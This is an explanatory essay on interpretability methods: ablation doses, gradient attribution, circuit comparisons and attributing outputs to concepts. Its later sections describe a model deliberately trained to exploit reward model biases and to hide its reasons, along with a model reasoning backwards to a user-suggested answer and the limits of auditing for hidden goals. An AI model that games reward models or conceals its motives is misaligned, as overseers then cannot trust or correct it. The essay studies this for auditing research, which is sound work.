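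Researchers can also remove a whole circuit and search for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that distinguish animate from inanimate things. The second search recovered almost nothing, so this method found no strong, compact backup. The paper acknowledges that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or that finding it might require a different search objective.

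### How much a removal removes

Ablation sounds like a single operation, but its strength varies with the replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the options on one scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a verdict. If a neuron's activity is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v gives

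dose = 2 × (v − m) / (a − a′)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner.

Suppose the neuron's activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 3, so the true statement gives a dose of +1 and the false one gives −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, which is three times the signal for the false statement, even though the experimenter may have meant only to remove the signal.

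In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that strongly affect the verdict, then varied the dose and measured how later components responded. For 68 of 81 later neurons and other directions, the contribution to the verdict changed with the dose, roughly along a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ to within about 9% of the response range. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 components. Many of these components normally oppose the verdict and oppose it less as the signal weakens. In an experiment with only one dose, this looks like self-repair. The researchers had selected the 81 components because the tokens they promote or suppress include words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for other components.

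Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2's name circuit followed the same rule. "Dormant" is a doubtful description of these seven because they respond gradually, whereas a backup that switches on at a threshold should stay flat and then rise. Gong and colleagues compare only two states, with the name movers present or absent, so they can't tell whether a head responds gradually or switches on at a threshold.

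The dose also affects how to read the paper's headline figure, that the one or two main neurons account for 53% to 57% of the total effect. The researchers calculated this by replacing those neurons' values with their values from the partner statement. Replacing every component's values in this way would turn the verdict on the true statement into the verdict on the false one, lowering the total by 200%. The main neurons therefore account for 26% to 28% of the largest possible change.

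### What each tool can miss

| Tool | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | What a component adds straight to the logits | Effects through later components |
| Removing one pathway | The loss while everything else remains | Redundant pathways |
| Removing several together | The loss from a whole group | Each member's share, and groups that nobody tested |
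| Keeping only one pathway | Whether it is enough by itself | Pathways that need a partner |
| Gradient estimates | The predicted effect of a change, from the local slope | Effects that level off or cancel |
| Graph influence | The strength of all paths through an attribution graph | Whether an effect is positive or negative, and changes in attention |

A component can score zero on direct logit attribution and still affect the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, describes late attention heads in a Gemma model that contribute nothing directly to the sign the model writes. Removing them on one type of problem changes that sign's lead over the other sign, because they act through later MLPs.

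Gradient estimates are popular because they are fast. Testing every neuron separately on a prompt of 1,024 tokens would take 2.7 billion runs of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study a shortcut that scores every component from two forward runs and one backward run:

estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × slope of the score

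The slope gives a poor estimate of a pathway's contribution when the score has levelled off. In the example with one rival, it predicts that removing a pathway lowers the probability by 0.02 percentage points, about one-thirtieth of the actual drop.

Attention has the same problem. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 higher, so it gets 99.97% of the attention. If a change lowers that score by 10, the token's share falls to 12%. The slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the later steps.

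Cancellation can also hide a component's effect. Suppose removing a component lowers the answer's logit by 2 directly but raises it by 1.8 through later components, so the true effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by one ninth, the estimate is also 2, and the component appears to have no effect. This can happen in language models because later components often counteract earlier ones.

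To fix this, the researchers repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the sizes of the results. An effect that cancels in the full estimate can then show up in some of the partial ones. Among the neurons with the worst misses that this corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected with strong cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

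### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues score each node in an attribution graph by its influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every arrow's weight, rescale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply them along each path and add up the results. Because this removes the signs, the score doesn't show whether a pathway raises or lowers a logit. If two pathways each add 5 to a logit and a third subtracts 2, the third gets 2/12 of the influence, or 17%, just as it would if it had added 2.

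To check these scores, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between graph influence and the measured change was 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked the pairs of features identically. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than the direct arrows alone did. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which connections matter most, but a rank correlation doesn't show that they get the strength of each connection right.

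In a stricter check, researchers changed the internal activity of the original model and of the corrected copy on which the graph is based, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the effects were less accurate than their directions. The researchers also froze attention in both models, so the comparison leaves out any differences in how attention would respond.

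This is especially a problem for measuring pathways. An arrow between neighbouring layers may be fairly reliable, but the estimated total effect of a pathway from layer 1 to the output accumulates error across many layers.

Two other scores measure how much of a graph consists of identified features rather than error terms. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens. The replacement score counts only paths to the output that start at the prompt rather than at an error term. For one prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61, respectively. The replacement score should be lower because losses multiply along a path. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at every step, only 64% of the influence remains explained after two steps.

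Pruning lowers completeness further. On the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness of 0.87, while keeping the default 55 gave 0.70. Both scores measure how much the graph covers. A graph could score well and still represent the wrong mechanism, so the interventions matter more.

### Two methods, two circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two fast attribution methods on six tasks and five models. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activity by the gradient averaged over several points between the altered prompt and the original. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total credit from one layer to the next.

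For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the 10% of components with the highest scores, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG and RelP, same task, heads and MLPs | 0.23 |
| EAP-IG and RelP, same task, single neurons | 0.16 |
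| EAP-IG on two different tasks, heads and MLPs | 0.56 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.23 share about 37% of their components. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

Redundancy is a weaker explanation for this disagreement than for two searches finding different circuits that both work. Both methods estimate the effect of patching each component, which researchers can also measure directly. When the estimates disagree this much, at least one method is probably inaccurate for many components. Researchers could find out which by patching the highest-scoring components from each method.

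Part of the high overlap between tasks comes from MLPs that EAP-IG selects for almost every task. In the two Gemma models, these MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Removing another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. A large drop in accuracy after ablation can therefore come from removing something that every task needs. Circuits made of single neurons were much more task-specific, but few of the same neurons appeared from one example to the next.

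### Telling complementary from redundant pathways

Whether two pathways are complementary can depend on the rival. In the invented example with numbers from 0 to 99, a last-digit pathway supports numbers ending in 5 and a size pathway supports 88 to 97. Their contributions to the lead of 95 are:

| Rival | From the last-digit pathway | From the size pathway | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
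| 94 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Either pathway alone is enough to put 95 ahead of 12, so researchers who compared 95 only with 12 would conclude that the pathways are redundant. But 95 needs one pathway to beat 85 and the other to beat 94. Researchers should therefore choose, for each pathway, rivals that it might fail to exclude, and report the answer's lead over each rival as well as the probability of the answer.

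They can then run the model four times, with both pathways, with each one alone and with neither, using a neutral replacement value rather than a negative one. A few intermediate doses would show whether later components respond gradually or switch on. In each run, they should also record the activity of the pathway they left in place. For pathways that meet only at the output, and with normalisation held fixed, the possible arrangements should give different results:

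| Arrangement | Direct contributions in a normal run | Remaining pathway when the other is removed | Excess in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Each excludes different rivals | Unchanged | About 0 |
| Redundant, both active | Both exclude the same rivals | Unchanged | About 0 |
| Main pathway and idle backup | Almost all from the main pathway | The backup becomes more active | Positive |
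| Two steps of one chain | Mostly from the later step | The later step becomes less active | Negative |

The excess in logits can't separate complementary pathways from redundant ones that are both active, so separating them depends on the choice of rivals. Complementary pathways that join in a late unit, as some of those for "DAG" and 95 do, can also have a negative excess. Unlike in a chain, removing one of these pathways leaves the other's early features unchanged.

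For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited only one group of features at a time. One could find out how much each path normally contributes by setting the last-digit and size features to neutral values, separately and together, and measuring how far 95 leads 85 and 94 each time.

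## Whether a behaviour can be attributed to one concept

People often explain a model's output by saying that the model did it because of X, where X might be a place, a planned rhyme or a hidden goal. When several pathways contribute to the output, this can mean at least four different things:

- X was necessary. Without its contribution, the output would have been different.
- X was sufficient. Its contribution would have produced the output without the other pathways.
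- X had the largest share. It added more to the output's logit than any other pathway did.
- X controls the output. Changing its activity can change what the model writes.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. In an invented example, a model has to name a soup ingredient, and the only candidates are "chocolate" and "vegetables". "Vegetables" has a logit of 9. A recipe pathway adds 10 to the logit of "chocolate", and a pathway for concept X adds 2.

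| Change | Logit of "chocolate" | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 95% |
| X removed | 10 | 73% |
| Recipe pathway removed | 2 | 0.1% |
| X set to the negative of its original value | 8 | 27% |

X is neither necessary nor sufficient for the answer. The model still chooses "chocolate" without X, and X supplies only a sixth of the logit. Yet X controls the answer, since pushing it below zero makes the model choose "vegetables".

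A small contribution can also be necessary. If "vegetables" had a logit of 11 instead of 9, "chocolate" would win 12 to 11 with X and lose 10 to 11 without it, although X's share would still be a sixth. Shapley values divide the credit between the pathways, but they don't show which of the four claims is true.

### Chocolate in the soup

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a real case much like this one. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements and scores the first model's answers. Reward models have biases, which a language model can learn to exploit. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to do this. They included a fictional study of reward model biases in its training data and trained it further to act on some of those biases. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal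 the reasons for its behaviour when asked.

One of the biases trained into the model is to include chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

In the attribution graph, features for reward model biases raised the logit of "chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but this pathway was quite weak. Several pathways that did not depend on the bias features contributed more. In these, features that respond to recipes without chocolate, such as features for herbs, raised the logit directly. The researchers suggest that training gave the model a strong "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate in any recipe, as well as its more general tendency to please reward models.

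Pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". The bias features therefore control this answer, although they don't contribute the most to it. The experiment doesn't establish whether they were necessary, because inhibiting a feature can change the answer even when removing it would not, as with X in the invented example. Setting the real bias features to a neutral value would test whether they were necessary, and doing the same to the recipe pathways would test whether the bias features were sufficient.

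The bias may also explain the answer through its effect on training. If the researchers are right that the tendency is hardwired, the recipe pathways favour chocolate because training rewarded that bias. The bias would then account for most of the support for "chocolate", even though the concept of a reward model bias contributed little when the model answered.

### Other behaviours of the same model

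The bias features had clearer effects on two behaviours that the researchers had never directly trained. One was adding a second poem about the poem a user had requested. The other was telling users to call 9-1-1, the US emergency number, when a conversation touched on the law. After a question about law schools, the model also sometimes urged the user to vote, which was a trained bias.

| Behaviour | Normal | Bias features inhibited |
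|---|---|---|
| Adding a poem about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Mentioning 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

(The last two rows come from 50 sampled responses under each condition.)

Urging people to vote was a trained behaviour, but inhibiting the bias features eliminated it from the samples. The behaviours therefore don't divide cleanly into trained ones with hardwired pathways and untrained ones driven by the bias features. The trained bias concerned political discussions, so training may not have built a separate pathway that works after a question about law schools.

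The activity of the bias features alone does not explain any of these responses. The clearest bias feature was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic. When they gave the model the same questions and statements without the conversation format, it was active in only one. In the graphs for the untrained behaviours, the bias features combined with features for poetry or law, which helps explain why a constant signal produced a different response in each conversation.

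### The planned rabbit

A rhyming couplet seems like a natural example of parallel pathways, because its last word has to rhyme and also make sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find rhyme features and meaning features that jointly promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The graph led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the final sound of the first line activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features supported "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line and also affected the words in between. For example, when the model wrote "like", the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which helped lead the line toward its ending.

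When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature at each token in turn, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

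The planned word is a much better candidate for a single explanation than the reward model biases in the soup example. Suppressing the planned word changes the line's ending, and adding it in other poems often makes the model write that word. But whether the plan was necessary depends on how we describe the behaviour. The "rabbit" plan seems necessary for ending the line with "rabbit", but not for rhyming, since the model could use "habit" instead.

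The graph still contains parallel contributions. Besides the rhyme features, it has features for words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab". It also has a late feature that lowers the logit of "rabbit" just before the model writes it. The researchers suspect that such features regulate confidence, but they aren't sure.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half the poems investigated. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. The original guess, that rhyme and meaning combine at the end of the line, may therefore be right for some poems.

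### Finding and naming the concept

To attribute an output to a concept, researchers first have to find that concept in the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active on all of them. But each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder got larger.

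Feature splitting occurs when several narrow features divide up what people would regard as one concept. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a general feature's role. A general feature for US cities might then respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles.

Supernodes work around feature splitting by grouping related features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form these groups automatically, using either what the features write to the residual stream or their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

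The result of an experiment depends on which features researchers group together as one concept. Suppose a concept adds 6 to a logit through six equal features, and researchers find only four of them. Setting those four to zero lowers the logit by 4, which understates the concept's contribution. Setting them to the negative of their original values lowers it by 8, which is more than the concept's full contribution.

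Feature labels can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at texts that activated the "_6 + _9" feature, they mistook it for a "sum = _5" feature because of the numbers that came next. Most concepts can't be checked as completely as addition can with operand plots, and the researchers expect much worse errors in labelling features for refusing requests, which come in dozens of gradations.

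Even a correct label may describe something that doesn't matter on a given prompt. One of the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt responds to text about law and government in Texas, but its connection to law probably had little to do with the answer "Austin".

Researchers have begun to automate this work with software that groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then uses language models to write and score a description of each group. This saves labour and makes the labels easier to compare. But a label that predicts when a feature is active may still misdescribe its role, as "sum = _5" did.

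A concept can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they omit the suppressed ones when the model does answer. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin". This works when researchers already suspect which concept is missing, but otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

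### The polyphony argument

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, conclude more broadly from parallel pathways that language models are polyphonic, meaning that groups of mechanisms, some more reliable than others, jointly produce a model's outputs. These mechanisms may complement, duplicate or outweigh one another.

In a "monophonic" picture, by contrast, understanding a subject depends on a single mechanism that underlies every ability that comes with it. We assume something like this when we judge other people. We expect someone who can explain how an engine works to be good at diagnosing its faults, and we doubt the understanding of someone who can't explain it.

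Queloz and Beckmann argue that these inferences are risky for language models. One set of mechanisms may produce a good explanation while another makes the predictions, so success at one task is weak evidence about the other. A model may also reach a correct answer through shallow rules, or give a wrong answer because other signals outweighed a sound procedure.

Two arithmetic examples show why it can be difficult to attribute a behaviour to one concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe the school method for adding 36 and 59, but researchers found no sign that it used that method. Llama-3.1-8B often gave the wrong month even after its addition neurons had computed the right sum.

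### Why the question of understanding matters

Queloz and Beckmann argue against dropping the question of whether models understand anything, because people who use models need an answer. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis.

A doctor can't tell from a model's 95% score on a medical benchmark whether it relied on superficial cues, or whether it will be right about her patient. Its record on similar cases would be more useful, but she doesn't know which cases are similar until she knows what the disease is. She therefore needs to know something about how the model produced its answer, such as whether it responds to the causes of the disease or only to words that often appear together.

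A sceptic could describe the better process as pattern matching that tracks the structure of the subject. Queloz and Beckmann say that this brings back the concept of understanding under another name, because the description also separates answers that deserve trust from those that don't. This is a good reason to keep the distinction, but a weaker reason to keep the word "understanding", which can suggest other human qualities that the doctor doesn't need to assume.

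### Sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann replace the monophonic picture with an account based on what they call sound circuitry. Features, connections and circuits are sound to the extent that they match the parts of the subject that matter for a task and the model's calculation uses this match to get correct answers. Soundness comes in degrees and applies only to a certain type of task and range of cases. A model's answers deserve trust if it has sound circuitry, it reliably uses that circuitry in the right cases, and that circuitry controls the output.

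*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes a medical prompt about a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. The question is which other symptom to check for, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's most likely answer was "visual disturbances".

In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activated features for its other symptoms. The model could instead have linked the words in the prompt directly to its answer. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion became "decreased appetite", which fits a disorder of the bile system that the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

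Queloz and Beckmann think this justifies trusting the model on this type of diagnosis in similar cases, and that a more general circuit can justify broader trust. Their example of a more general circuit is the set of 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. That model's mistakes with months show why the circuit also has to control the output.

Control is the hardest of these conditions to check. Pushing the preeclampsia features below zero changed the answer, but so did pushing the bias features below zero in the soup example, where other pathways contributed more. Setting the preeclampsia features to a neutral value would be a better test.

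### The objection from human minds

An obvious objection is that human minds also contain many mechanisms. Theories of the mind have long divided it into parts, as in Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" or Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow systems. If this doesn't stop us from attributing understanding to people, it's not clear why it should stop us with models.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain does many things at once, but they argue that the monophonic picture still works in practice for people, because a person's abilities go together reliably enough for us to infer one from another. They attribute this to coordination inside the mind, support from outside it, or both. They say that the abilities of language models do not yet go together as reliably.

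This reply is plausible, but it changes what the argument depends on. If we can infer one ability from another in a mind with many mechanisms, then having many mechanisms can't by itself make such inferences fail. Their reliability depends on how strongly a particular model's abilities are correlated. Researchers could measure this without looking inside the model, by asking it to explain, predict and diagnose the same cases and checking whether it tends to succeed or fail at all three together.

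### Mechanisms that different tasks share

Some abilities share a mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. One part of the computation represents the word "small", another the request for an opposite, and a third the language.

The first two parts use many of the same features in every language. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language, but the synonym features had to be set to six times their natural strength. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" also worked across languages, and replacing the language features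 changed the language of the answer.

The sharing between languages is only partial. Features for a meaning such as "large" tend to have stronger direct effects on English words, while output in other languages depends more on features for words in the language being used. Still, a model's success with opposites in English is some evidence of how it will do in French. The monophonic inference can therefore work for a particular pair of abilities, even if it isn't safe in general.

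It is often reasonable to attribute an output to one concept once we specify the alternative. In this example, no single concept explains why the model writes the French word for "large". But the language features explain why the word is French rather than English, the features for opposites explain why it isn't a synonym of "small", and the features for "small" explain why it isn't the opposite of "hot".

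### Different circuits with the same function

Queloz and Beckmann regard the low-overlap name circuits in GPT-2 as the clearest challenge to the idea that understanding is located in one place in a model. But circuits with different connections can still work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Given a sequence such as "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", the model should write "D".

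One study kept the task the same and changed only how common the tokens were in the training data. It used four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and ran the circuit search three times for each in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

The circuits' connections suggested that they specialised by frequency band, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also suggested that the model represents common and rare tokens interchangeably for this task.

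The search method may create the apparent differences. It removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal does too much damage. Suppose either of two connections, P and Q, is enough for the task. If the search tests P first, it removes P, because Q is still there, and then has to keep Q. If it tests Q first, it keeps P instead. The two searches find different circuits in the same model doing the same task. Makou and colleagues think small differences in token frequency can determine which connection the search keeps.

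A negative result like this is useful only if the tests could have found a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that copying and recall relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference.

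How researchers test a circuit also matters. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. It also makes circuits with different connections harder to tell apart.

The phrase "one mechanism" slightly overstates the evidence. The study found no reliable sign that the models process common and rare tokens differently, but the models could still use several redundant pathways for both. It also didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, but neither task is much like explaining an engine or diagnosing a disease.

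### One circuit with several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples from two tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for one circuit that could handle both. In entity binding, the model has to remember, for instance, which object is in which box.

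They scored each circuit by

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

where the score is the lead of the correct answer's logit over that of a wrong alternative. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
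|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on a mixture of addition and entity binding did well on both tasks, although the circuits found on each task separately did not work on the other. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had mostly combined connections from the two separate circuits, which the faithfulness scores did not show.

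Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing could happen within one task. They made several versions of each of four tasks, for example by changing the wording or the number of people in a sentence. They found a circuit for each version and tested whether it also worked on related versions, for a total of 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
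|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs. But entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects one task. The one-way transfers are also ambiguous, because one version may need everything the other needs plus something extra. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms.

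Rai and colleagues' results for copying agree with those of Makou and colleagues, although the two studies emphasise different conclusions. Every pair of copying circuits transferred both ways. Both studies suggest that transfer is a better test than comparing lists of connections. In Rai and colleagues' results, the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) as for pairs that transferred only one way (0.55).

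Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before searching for circuits, to avoid mixing mechanisms. They estimate how much each connection matters on each example, group examples with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which is sensible because the estimates may be inaccurate.

### What this means for auditing

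One hope for this research is that auditors could use it to inspect a model for deception or hidden goals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is optimistic about the idea but warns against exaggerating how ready its methods are. It says researchers may "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that there is a very significant likelihood of missing the computation that matters. It also says that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

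Ameisen and colleagues' graphs can fail on the kind of prompt an auditor would care about. In one example, a user wrote to Claude 3.5 Haiku in scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The successful cases are also easier than a real audit. In one, a user asked for help with a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423 and suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's reasoning consistently led to the new answer. This is good evidence that the suggestion controls the result, and it doesn't depend on pushing features outside their normal range. But the researchers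 had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor might not have.

The same problem applies to the model that recommended chocolate. In a replication of that model, Anthropic researchers found a feature related to exploiting reward model biases. They were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team discover the hidden goal, because they had not run such an audit.

An auditor who finds a suspicious concept still has to decide which claim to test. Bias features that are active in every conversation are worth investigating, but their activity doesn't show that they caused any particular answer. Even if inhibiting them changes the soup answer, removing the concept might not stop the model from recommending chocolate, because the stronger recipe pathways would remain. To test this directly, an auditor could set the bias features to a neutral value and ask the model about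 many different recipes.
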